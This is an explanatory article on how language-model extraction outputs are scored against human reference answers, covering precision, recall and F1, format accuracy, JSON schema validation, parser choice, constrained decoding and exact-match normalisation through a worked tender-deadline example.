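# Scoring generated answers against human annotations with exact match, token-overlap F1 and format accuracy

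## Extracting answers from text and checking them against a reference

Structured extraction means finding particular facts in a text and recording them as named fields that a computer program can use. For example, a tender notice can be turned into a short record of the buyer, the contract value and the closing date. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, now often do this work. Researchers usually evaluate a model by comparing its answers with answers that people wrote. Exact match, token-overlap F1 and format accuracy are three common automatic scores for this comparison.

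The task is older than language models. From 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a series of Message Understanding Conferences, where research teams ran their systems on the same texts. In 1992 the texts were newspaper articles about terrorism in Latin America, and each system had to fill in a template with the date, place, perpetrators, victims and damage. *FASTUS*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, describes one of the competing systems and distinguishes extraction from text understanding. In extraction, only a fraction of the text matters (about a tenth in their articles), the facts go into a simple form fixed in advance, and the writer's nuances don't matter.

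That description still fits, though the texts have changed. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (*MIMIC-Note-Extract*, 2026) turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables of allergies, medications and findings. At the drug companies Bayer and Roche, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (*From archive to resource*, 2026) searched old animal-study reports for details such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood sample. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, 2026) worked on documents of up to hundreds of pages that the German central bank has to check before it accepts a security as collateral. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, 2026) point out that researchers who pool the results of many studies must also turn each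 narrative report into table rows before they can calculate anything.

*Transfer Learning for Information Extraction with Limited Data* (2020) deals with public bidding documents in Japan. The fields include the announcement date and the deadlines for bids, for questionnaires and for proving that a bidder qualifies, so a system may extract the wrong date.

### JSON and schemas

Language models usually return the record as JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard for it, defines a JSON object as a pair of curly brackets around name/value pairs. A colon stands between the name and its value, and a comma between one pair and the next. A value can be a string of text, a number, true, false, null (an explicit "nothing here"), a list or another object. This is a complete JSON object with one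 field:

```
{"closing_date": "14 March 2026"}
```

A schema is a second document that lays down which fields the object must have and of what type. JSON Schema's *Creating your first schema*, a tutorial for the standard of that name, builds one up from a few keywords. "Type" fixes the kind of value, "properties" lists the fields, and "required" names those that may not be absent. An empty schema accepts anything, so the only constraints are the ones its author writes in. For the object above, a schema could read:

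```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"closing_date": {"type": "string"}},
  "required": ["closing_date"]
}
```

A validator is a program that checks whether the output fits the schema, without looking at the source text. This schema would accept "14 May 2026" or "no idea", since both are strings. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer". If a model returns "American country music artist" instead of the first, its output still passes every schema check.

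### Reference answers

An extracted value is checked against a reference answer, or gold answer, which a human annotator wrote or marked as correct. For *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave annotators each document, the schema to fill in and guidelines for ambiguous cases, then checked the results. Annotating the 35 documents took 67.9 hours. Seven company financial filings took 56.1 of those hours, about eight hours each, because their schema had 369 fields. The Bayer reports went faster, but an expert who already knew their formats still needed about 86 hours to fill in 44 fields for 205 studies, or 25 minutes per study, compared with 1.6 minutes for the model.

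References are made in different ways. In the German prospectuses, annotators marked passages as evidence, but only enough to settle whether a security was eligible, so two annotators could mark different passages for the same fact. For *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had a language model invent the records first and then write an email around each one. They then checked the pairs by hand and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Singh and colleagues combined human review with a second pass by a language model that flagged missing fields and values the source didn't support. About 3% of the sampled text records still contained an error, so a reference can be wrong even after careful review.

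### Why the scores are automatic

A person could also read the source and say whether the extracted value is right, without using a reference. Judged correctness here means the verdict of that person, or of a model used in their place. Evaluators would prefer this measure, but it is too expensive to collect for much of a large collection.

Schwethelm and colleagues spent €1,894.61 running their extraction over all 300,720 discharge summaries. To check the output, three doctors compared extracted items with the original text and made 13,744 decisions. This covered 171 cases for each of ten sections of the summaries, which is fewer than one summary in a thousand. The check applies only to one frozen version of the pipeline, so the doctors would have had to repeat it if the team had changed the model or reworded the instructions.

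Such changes are routine. The Bayer team revised its instructions repeatedly and reviewed the output by hand each time. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared 22 models under five ways of prompting on 995 test cases, and running every combination produces 109,450 outputs. A short script can compare that many outputs with their references in minutes and gives the same results on every run. Its weakness is that it compares characters, so unlike the doctors, it can't recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

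Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* describes the scoring at the 1991 Message Understanding Conference, where a program credited answers that matched the key and displayed mismatches to a person, who gave full, partial or no credit under written guidelines. The automatic scores used today mostly omit this human review.

### Precision, recall and F1

Once somebody, or some rule, has decided which answers are right, the counting can begin. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the system gave. A false positive (FP) is an answer it gave that is wrong, or that fills a field for which the reference has nothing. A false negative (FN) is a reference answer that it failed to give. Two ratios follow:

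- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the given answers that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference answers that the system found.

In Chinchor's analogies, precision is the number of bull's-eyes divided by the number of darts thrown, and recall is the score of someone who reads the whole answer key and then writes down as much of it as they remember.

Hobbs and colleagues explain precision and recall with an example. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and the system gives 80, of which 60 are correct. That makes 60 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives, so precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%.

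Precision and recall can differ widely, so both are worth reporting. In the Bayer reports, the model returned the country of the animal supplier in only 35.5% of the cases where it should have (recall), but 93.4% of the countries it returned were correct (precision). Roche's pipeline found every anaesthetic used before blood collection (100% recall), but 73% of the anaesthetics it returned were correct (precision).

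F1 puts precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the small count, F1 is 120/180, or 66.7%, slightly below the ordinary average of precision and recall, 67.5%. The difference grows when precision and recall are far apart. If a system gives only one of 100 answers and gets it right, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. The ordinary average is then about 50%, but F1 is about 2%. F1 leaves out true negatives, the fields that are blank in both the system's output and the reference, so correctly leaving a field blank doesn't raise the score.

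The formulas are fixed, but what goes into them varies from one evaluation to the next, and wrong values cause most of the trouble. Suppose that in the small count all 20 wrong answers are wrong values for fields that do have a reference answer. The conferences counted such a value against the system twice, once as a bad answer given and once as a good answer missed. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count it as a false positive only, and Hamotskyi and colleagues as a false negative only. The same 80 answers then come out like this:

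| A wrong value counts as | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false positive and false negative | 60 | 20 | 40 | 75% | 60% | 66.7% |
| false positive only | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| false negative only | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 75% |

Under the last rule, a system can fill every field with nonsense without losing precision, as long as each field has a reference answer. Two papers may therefore report F1 scores of 75% and 67% for identical output.

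The definition of "right" varies just as much. The Bayer and Roche evaluation counts a partial match as a true positive, such as "Oral" where the expert wrote "Oral Gavage". Chinchor gives a partial match half a point. The unit of counting can change too. So far it has been the field, but applying the same formula to the words inside a single answer gives token-overlap F1. If a results table says only "F1", it is unclear whether the score counts fields or words.

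### Five answers to one question

One invented example is enough to set the three scores side by side. The source text is a single sentence: "The tender, issued by the City of Leeds, closes on 14 March 2026." The required output is a JSON object with a string field named closing_date, as in the schema above. The reference answer is "14 March 2026". Five outputs come back, and a person who has read the sentence judges each one by its meaning:

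| Output | What the model returned | Person's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026"}` | accept |
| B | `{"closing_date": "14 May 2026"}` | reject |
| C | `{"closing_date": "2026-03-14"}` | accept |
| D | `The closing date is 14 March 2026.` | accept |
| E | `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026",}` | accept |

Judged correctness is 4 out of 5. Only B would make a bidder miss the deadline.

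The other four give the right day, but three of them differ from A in ways that also occur in real systems. C writes the same date in another notation, much as the German prospectus system turned "up to 10.000,00€" into "up to EUR 10.000". D would serve a human reader, but a program that expects an object can't use it. E differs from A only by the comma before the closing bracket. JSON's grammar doesn't allow that comma, although Bray allows a parser, the program that reads JSON, to accept more than the grammar does. Ferguson and colleagues found this error in 31 of the 103 extractions that failed to yield valid JSON, and note that JavaScript tolerates the comma while strict JSON parsers reject it.

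The penalty for each kind of error should depend on who receives the output. When ranking their prompting methods, Tenckhoff and colleagues deducted one point for a text value that deviated from the reference and fifteen for an output with no usable object. On that scale, D, which has the right date, scores far worse than B, whose date would make the bidder two months late. The scale makes sense for a pipeline that stops when it receives a sentence, but it would not suit a person reading the answers.

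Format accuracy is the share of outputs that a program can parse and that meet the stated form, whether or not the date is correct. Exact match is 1 when the answer and the reference are identical after some tidying of both strings, and 0 otherwise. Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit based on how many words the answer and the reference share. The three scores have different totals for these five outputs.

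## Format accuracy

Exact match and token-overlap F1 both compare a value with a reference, so a script first has to extract that value from the model's output. Format accuracy measures how often this extraction succeeds. The script runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one an output fails.

### Checking an output step by step

The script first looks for the answer in the output. Ideally the output is only a JSON object, but a model may put a sentence before the object or a comment after it. The parser then reads the text character by character and either builds the object or reports an error. In the tender example, D fails at the first character because no JSON value can begin with a capital T. E parses as far as the comma before the closing bracket, then fails.

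The next check is on the root, the outermost value. The JSON standard allows a bare string there, so an output consisting only of `"14 March 2026"`, with its quotation marks, would parse, but a program looking for a closing_date field would find none. Singh and colleagues therefore accept only an object or a list at the root. Last, the validator compares the parsed output with the schema and catches a missing closing_date, or a list where the schema requires an object.

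For an output r and a schema s, the result is a single pass or fail:

pass(r, s) = 1 if r parses, has an object or list at its root and validates against s; otherwise 0

Format accuracy = (pass₁ + pass₂ + … + pass_N) / N

A, B and C pass, so the five example outputs score 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The score depends on how much the schema asks for. Suppose the receiving database stores dates in the ISO notation, with the year first and everything in digits. The author of the schema can require this with a pattern:

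```
"closing_date": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"
}
```

| Output | Strict parser | Schema: any string | Schema: ISO date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026"}` | pass | pass | fail |
| B: `{"closing_date": "14 May 2026"}` | pass | pass | fail |
| C: `{"closing_date": "2026-03-14"}` | pass | pass | pass |
| D: `The closing date is 14 March 2026.` | fail | not reached | not reached |
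| E: `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026",}` | fail | not reached | not reached |
| Format accuracy | | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The reference answer, "14 March 2026", would fail the ISO schema too, so an answer that followed the schema could never be an exact match. The format rule and the annotators' convention therefore have to agree. One simple check is to run the reference answers through the validator before scoring any model, as Ferguson and colleagues did with their annotations.

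The required format can be a template of tags instead of JSON. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked models to put their reasoning between one pair of tags and their answer between another, and defined format accuracy as the share of outputs that matched this template. Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on whole responses gave 67.0% correct answers and 96.0% format accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Training it on the answer part alone raised correct answers to 71.8%, but none of the outputs followed the template. Training it on whole responses first and then on answers gave 73.7% correct answers and 96.3% format accuracy.

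### Partial credit for structure

The pass rate treats a record with one missing field like a record with nothing in it. To tell such cases apart, Singh and colleagues also compute graded scores from the paths in a record. A path is the route from the root to a single value, such as closing_date, contact.email or, for the first entry in a list, items.0.name. Let G be the set of paths in the reference record, P the set of paths in the output and O the paths that occur in both. Then:

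- Path recall = |O| / |G|, the share of the expected paths that are present.
- Structure coverage = 2|O| / (|P| + |G|), the F1 score over the two sets of paths.
- Type safety = the share of paths in P whose value has the type that the schema requires.

Suppose a fuller tender record has four paths: buyer, contract_value, closing_date and contact.email. A model returns the first three but omits the email address, and it writes the contract value as the string "250000" where the schema requires a number. Path recall is 3/4, or 75%. Structure coverage is 6/7, or 86%, because the output has no extra paths. Type safety is 2/3, or 67%. The pass rate is 0 whether or not the schema requires the email address, because the contract value has the wrong type.

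Path recall and structure coverage require a reference record, although they don't use its values. The pass rate requires only the schema, so a team can compute it on unannotated documents. Paths include list positions, so if the reference lists two contacts and the model returns three, the third produces extra paths even though the schema may allow any number of contacts.

Graded scores are informative only if the evaluator computes them for outputs that fail validation. In Singh and colleagues' overall results, type safety equals the pass rate to three decimal places for all 21 models. We would expect this if failed outputs score zero, since outputs that pass the validator already have the right types.

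### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser rejects any output that breaks the format, while a lenient parser repairs the output or searches it for the answer. Tenckhoff and colleagues use both and sort the outputs into three groups: those that parse cleanly, those containing a JSON object that a regular expression can extract from the surrounding text, and those that fail both ways.

With the schema that accepts any string, the five example outputs score 60% under a strict parser. If the parser deletes a comma before a closing bracket, E also passes and the score is 80%. A search for curly brackets finds nothing in D, but a second language model that reads the sentence and returns the date would bring the score to 100%. A published format accuracy therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the parser.

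The choice of parser can matter more than the choice of model. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two parsers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They told the models to finish with "The final answer is" and a number. One parser was a regular expression that looked for those words followed directly by digits. The other was a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, that read the response and picked out the answer. For the same responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy was 43.7% with the regular expression and 75.5% with Claude 3 Haiku.

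The regular expression would miss "The final answer is $460", for instance, because of the dollar sign. Switching to a more lenient parser raised Gemma 2 9B's score by only 3.5 points but Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 43.5, enough to overtake Llama 3 8B, which it had trailed by 21. These models are old now, but a strict pattern still favors any model that happens to use the expected wording.

A model used as a parser can make mistakes, so Tam and colleagues checked the approach by having people extract the answers from 300 responses by hand. GPT-4 Turbo's extractions matched the human ones in 97.7% of cases. Among the cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku's extractions matched GPT-4 Turbo's most closely.

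Simpler repairs carry risks too. If a bidding document has several deadlines, a search for the first date in a long response may return the deadline for questions instead of the one requested. If an output breaks off halfway through a list and a parser adds the missing brackets, the result can pass schema validation with half of the entries missing.

### Format failure or lack of knowledge

When an answer scores zero, the model may not have known it, or may have known it and written it in the wrong form. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, measured the second problem separately. They gave ten open models the same multiple-choice, yes/no and mathematics questions in English and Bengali and prescribed the form of the answer. Their response error rate is the share of responses that don't begin with any of the valid answers to the question:

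Response error rate = (responses that begin with no valid answer) / (all responses)

A response that begins with the wrong option is not a response error, because its format is valid. Exact match in the study requires the response to begin with the correct option, so it cannot exceed 1 minus the response error rate. As a third measure, a language model judged whether each response was correct in meaning, regardless of its format.

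| Model and language | Exact match | Response error rate | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 46.8% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bengali | 59.9% | 24.7% | 76.7% |
| Mistral 7B, English | 17.0% | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, English | 45.8% | 49.4% | 93.5% |

Qwen2.5 7B nearly always used the right form in Bengali, so its low score reflects wrong answers. The larger Qwen2.5 model gave many right answers that were marked wrong because of their form. DeepSeek-R1 70B had the highest judged score in English of all ten models but ranked next to last on exact match. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so about half of its responses didn't begin with an option.

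The response error rate doesn't depend on the judge, which is useful because the judge was not always reliable. On one English benchmark, the judge rated seven models between 35% and 42% correct, although their exact-match scores ranged from 58% to 91% and five of the seven had almost no format errors.

### Why outputs fail

Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on their 35 documents, which makes 210 attempts. 107 of them produced a valid record, so format accuracy was 51%. They sorted the other 103 by cause:

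| Cause | Outputs | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Comma before a closing bracket | 31 | both Claude and both Gemini models |
| Document over the provider's page limit | 20 | both Claude models |
| JSON that breaks off | 9 | both Claude and both Gemini models |
| Input too long for the model | 2 | both Claude models |

Only 40 of the failures, the stray commas and the truncated objects, are errors in JSON that a model wrote. In 22 others, the provider's service refused the document, so no model produced any output. Excluding these 22 raises format accuracy from 51% to 57% (107 of 188). A lenient parser could not recover the empty responses, but if it could recover all 31 outputs with stray commas, 138 of all 210 attempts (66%) would pass.

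Many of the failures are due to the schema. The company filings, with 369 fields each, account for 19 of the 41 empty responses and 20 of the 31 stray commas, and no model returned a valid record for any of them. The text records of Singh and colleagues are much easier, with four fields in the median schema. Six of their 21 models produced no unparseable output in 5,000 records, while the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, produced 659 unparseable outputs, or 13.2%. These results date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better, but they show that format accuracy on small schemas is a poor guide to format accuracy on large ones.

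### Constrained decoding

Instead of repairing bad output afterwards, software can prevent it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software picks one of them. Constrained decoding steps in between:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what may follow what.
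2. At each step, it works out which tokens would keep the output within the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token from these.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers for the tender question, suppose the model starts with a curly bracket with probability 0.4 and the word "The" with probability 0.6. When it reaches the month, it writes "March" with probability 0.8 and "May" with probability 0.2. After the date, it closes the bracket with probability 0.7 and writes a comma with probability 0.3. The schema allows no second field, and every other step is certain.

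Without constraints, the model returns A with probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 22.4%, and B with probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 5.6%, so only 28% of outputs are valid. With constraints, the software masks "The" and the comma, so both bracket steps become certain. A then has a probability of 80% and B 20%. Format accuracy rises from 28% to 100%, but one output in five still has the wrong month, because the format allows "May".

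Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general rule. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the sums from the last step of the list, one for each token of an answer Y, then:

P(Y with constraints) = P(Y without constraints) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

For A, this is 0.224 / (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.8. Each sum is at most 1, so the probability of an allowed answer can only rise or stay the same. From this they conclude that constraints never lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the grammar allows the correct answer. The last condition fails in the ISO example, where the schema requires "2026-03-14" but the reference is "14 March 2026", so the mask makes the reference answer impossible.

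The proof also counts a right answer in an unusable form as wrong, as a pipeline would. In the invented example, a person who accepted D and E would see no improvement, assuming the model names the right month equally often in a sentence, because it would be right four times out of five with or without the constraints.

Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee a valid record. If the model reaches its output length limit in the middle of an object, the object stays incomplete. The provider's software may also be unable to convert a schema into a grammar. Two tests of the method on extraction tasks had problems with validity.

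### Two tests on extraction

Both tests are ablations, which change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Singh and colleagues tested three models on 115 meeting transcripts. In the basic setting, the prompt included the schema. In the other setting, the prompt was the same, but the provider also enforced the schema. Value accuracy is the share of reference values that the model reproduced exactly.

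| Model | Pass rate, prompt only | Pass rate, enforced | Value accuracy, prompt only | Value accuracy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.237 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.773 | 0.869 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.869 | 0.808 | 0.180 | 0.173 |

Value accuracy changed by between −0.007 and +0.033. The pass rate rose by almost ten points for both Gemini models but stayed below 100%, while about seven fewer GPT-5.4 records passed. Singh and colleagues don't explain the remaining failures, but they capped the output at 2,048 tokens, so some objects may have been cut off. With 115 records and three models, the test can rule out a large effect on the values, but not a small one.

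Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with each provider's structured output mode, which enforces the schema. The number of valid records fell from 107 to 77, mainly because the providers support only part of the JSON Schema standard and reject schemas that are too large or too complex. All three rejected the résumé schema, so the number of valid résumé records fell from 26 out of 42 to none.

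Where a provider accepted the schema, enforcing it raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On research papers, the share of fields GPT-5.2 filled correctly rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. The first figure was low largely because the model had returned so few valid records. On credit agreements, GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and this was the only category where all its records had been valid without enforcement. Most of the drop in validity thus comes from what the providers' services supported in early 2026, and a different schema or provider could give a different result.

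### Does enforcing a format make the answers worse?

Tam and colleagues argued in 2024 that format restrictions damage reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.6% of the GSM8K problems in free text, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with a given set of fields, and 29.9% with the provider's JSON mode switched on. Unparseable output couldn't explain the loss, since almost all of the JSON parsed. On another task, the model in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before reasoning. Format restrictions could help on tasks with a fixed set of answers. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose one of 49 diagnoses, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode.

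Later studies measure the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (2026), by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, compares the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, while the share of outputs in the right format rose from 55.7% to 92.2%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from asking for the format. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in eleven open models. With the prompt and format held constant, enforcement matched or beat free generation, and the largest gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as "exactly four letters". *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a causal analysis by other researchers that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

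Not all the newer evidence agrees. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop, on short puzzles. Enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the right answers given without enforcement were in unusable objects. Counting only right answers that a program could use, the share fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

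These results don't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same. A grammar that has room only for an answer keeps the model from writing out its reasoning first, and this seems to hurt small models most. Extraction usually needs less reasoning than a mathematics problem because the answer is already in the text, which may be why enforcement hardly changed the values in the test on meeting transcripts.

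That assumption isn't safe for every model. Ray also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries, a task much closer to extraction. Every output was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For one 30-minute meeting, the enforced output had the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

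Tenckhoff and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in their emails. Enforcing a schema that the prompt already contained cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18 and missing fields and values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and superfluous fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since an output that fails to parse has no values to count as wrong. But the number of completely correct records also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, even though about 1,600 more outputs were usable. Enforcing the schema without describing it in the prompt lowered that number to 6,129.

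## Exact match and text normalisation

Once the parser has returned a value, the simplest way to score it is to check whether it is the same string as the reference answer. The usual version of this check comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, a crowdworker highlighted the answer in the text. The development and test questions have at least two further answers each, because people often highlight slightly different words. The exact match score is the percentage of answers that match at least one reference exactly, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

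The official scoring script, a copy of which is on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, fixes the details. For a generated answer p and a set of reference answers R:

match(p, R) = 1 if norm(p) = norm(r) for at least one r in R; otherwise 0

Exact match = 100 × (match₁ + match₂ + … + match_N) / N

N is the number of questions in the dataset, including any the model did not answer, which score 0.

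### The four steps

The function norm converts both strings to lowercase, deletes punctuation, replaces articles with a space, then collapses runs of spaces and trims the ends, always in that order. The table shows these steps applied to three strings from the tender example: the buyer's name with stray words and marks around it, output C, and the reference answer for the closing date.

| After this step | Buyer | Output C | Reference |
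|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `The City of Leeds,` | `2026-03-14` | `14 March 2026` |
| Lowercase | `the city of leeds,` | `2026-03-14` | `14 march 2026` |
| Delete punctuation | `the city of leeds` | `20260314` | `14 march 2026` |
| Replace articles | ` city of leeds` | `20260314` | `14 march 2026` |
| Collapse spaces | `city of leeds` | `20260314` | `14 march 2026` |

The buyer's name now matches a reference of "City of Leeds". Output C is now the single token "20260314", which is even less like the reference than before, so it scores 0 although the person accepted it.

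With a strict parser, only A matches among the five outputs. B has the wrong month, and D and E give no value to compare, so exact match is 1 out of 5, or 20%. If the parser repairs E's stray comma, the score rises to 2 out of 5, or 40%, while the person accepted four of the five.

The script removes punctuation before articles, and this order can change the result. It normalises "Lot A-1" to "lot a1". If it removed articles first, it would treat the "a" before the hyphen as an article and produce "lot 1".

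### Wrong answers that normalisation turns into matches

These steps suit names and short phrases, which make up most of SQuAD. Only 19.8% of its answers are dates or other numbers. Records extracted from tenders or invoices contain far more amounts, dates and reference numbers, and there a single punctuation mark can carry the meaning. Under the SQuAD script, each of these wrong answers counts as an exact match:

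| Reference | Wrong answer | Both become |
|---|---|---|
| 10.50 | 1050 | `1050` |
| -5 | 5 | `5` |
| 2026-1-11 | 2026-11-1 | `2026111` |
| C# | C++ | `c` |
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | `hepatitis` |

The first error makes a price a hundred times too high, and the third moves a January deadline to November.

The script deletes only the 32 punctuation marks of ASCII, the basic English character set. As a result, "$100" matches "100" but "€100" doesn't, and a negative number keeps its sign if the writer used the typographic minus instead of a hyphen. The article rule is also specific to English. On German text, it leaves "der" and "die" in place but deletes the preposition "an".

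Evaluators have therefore changed the normalisation steps. *LitSeg* (2026), on question answering over literary texts, lowercases and strips punctuation but keeps articles. This preserves the "A" in "hepatitis A", but "the City of Leeds" no longer matches "City of Leeds". *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extraction under a schema, recommends stripping punctuation only from the ends of a string, which preserves decimal points and the hyphens inside identifiers but can still remove a leading minus sign. IBM's evaluation software offers exact match with separate options for ignoring case, punctuation and numbers. The numbers option deletes all digits, so "3 March" would match "17 March".

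*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* recommends exact match alongside BLEU because most of its values are one to five tokens long, and BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, works poorly on such short strings. It treats exact match as a strict lower bound on the true share of correct values. That holds for its own mild normalisation, but the SQuAD steps can raise the score above the true share, as the table of wrong answers shows.

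*From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of methods for representing the meaning of text, describes the same trade-off in search engines, where normalisation generally raises recall and lowers precision. One of its examples is the French word PECHE, which can mean fishing, a peach or a sin when written in capitals without accents. In scoring, each extra normalisation step accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on the field. Lowercasing a buyer's name does almost no harm, but lowercasing a case-sensitive product code can make two different products match.

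### Right answers that still fail

Normalisation doesn't change an answer's wording, so a correct answer can still fail. In *QUASAR*, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) tested people on trivia questions, and the script marked them wrong for typing "0" when the reference was "zero". "March 14, 2026" becomes "march 14 2026", which fails because it has the same three tokens as the tender reference but in a different order. "UK" also fails against "United Kingdom". Even when they use the same wording, people disagree about how much of it belongs to the answer ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"), which is the main reason human answers to the SQuAD test questions reached only 77.0% exact match.

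One remedy is to list more reference answers. For questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and NQ-Open, *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) counts an answer as a match if it matches any accepted string. In the tender example, adding "2026-03-14" to the references would make output C a match. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that somebody has to collect these aliases, and recommends exact match mainly for short, unambiguous answers such as names or multiple-choice options.

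A normalisation rule can also be written for a single field. *Bundesrecht* (2026) deals with references to German statutes, in which "S." is short for "Satz" (sentence). The direct output of its parser kept the abbreviation, so 94 of the 104 references that contained it failed to match the annotation. Expanding the abbreviation corrected all 94, and none of the 2,944 references in the test went from right to wrong. Unlike deleting all punctuation, this rule changes one known abbreviation in one field, so it has little chance of merging two different answers.

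Empty fields can also inflate exact match. In the same evaluation, a field for the letter of a subclause ("Buchstabe") matched in 2,935 of 2,944 rows (99.7%), but only 29 rows had a letter. In the others, an empty extraction counted as correct when the annotation was also empty. If all nine errors fell on the 29 rows with a letter, the match rate on those rows would be 69% (20 of 29).

Evaluators also differ in how they score an answer against several references. SQuAD takes the best match. *Rank4Gen* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four normalisation steps but averages over the references. If the tender question had the two references "14 March 2026" and "2026-03-14", outputs A and C would each score 1 under the SQuAD rule and 0.5 under averaging. No answer could score 1 under averaging, because no string matches both references.

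Scoring can instead be made more lenient by allowing the model several answers. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), can report a score "@k", which Stanford CRFM's *Metrics* defines as the best result over k outputs and all references. The invented model from the discussion of constrained decoding writes the right month 80% of the time, so its exact match is 80%. If two outputs are independent, its exact match @2 is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

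### Numbers and dates as values

JSON distinguishes the number 42 from the string "42", and most programming languages treat them as unequal. The SQuAD script accepts only strings and stops with an error when it tries to lowercase a number. Converting every value to text first avoids this error but can produce wrong scores, which is worse. The number 42.0 becomes "42.0", and removing punctuation then turns it into "420", which fails to match a reference of 42 but matches a reference of 420.

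A typed comparison avoids this by reading both sides as the type the schema gives for the field. For a number field, 42, 42.0 and "42" are the same value. If the schema forbids the string, the validator has already counted that error in format accuracy, and exact match need not count it again. Identifiers should be compared as strings, because "007" and "7" would be equal as numbers. For a date field, the script reads "2026-03-14" and "14 March 2026" as the same day. Output C now passes, which raises the example's score to 2 out of 5 with a strict parser and 3 out of 5 with E repaired. B still fails, as it should. The evaluator has to choose a convention for dates like 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

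Numbers may also need a tolerance, because models round. A common rule accepts a generated value p for a reference r if

|p − r| ≤ t × |r|

With a tolerance t of 1%, a contract value of 250,000 would match anything from 247,500 to 252,500, which may be acceptable. The same tolerance applied to the year 2026 would accept every year from 2006 to 2046, so t has to be set separately for each field.

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) uses a version of exact match that ignores case, spaces, the order of list items, duplicates and rounding errors. These allowances are sensible for a list of keywords, but in a list of payments, two equal amounts may be separate payments rather than duplicates.

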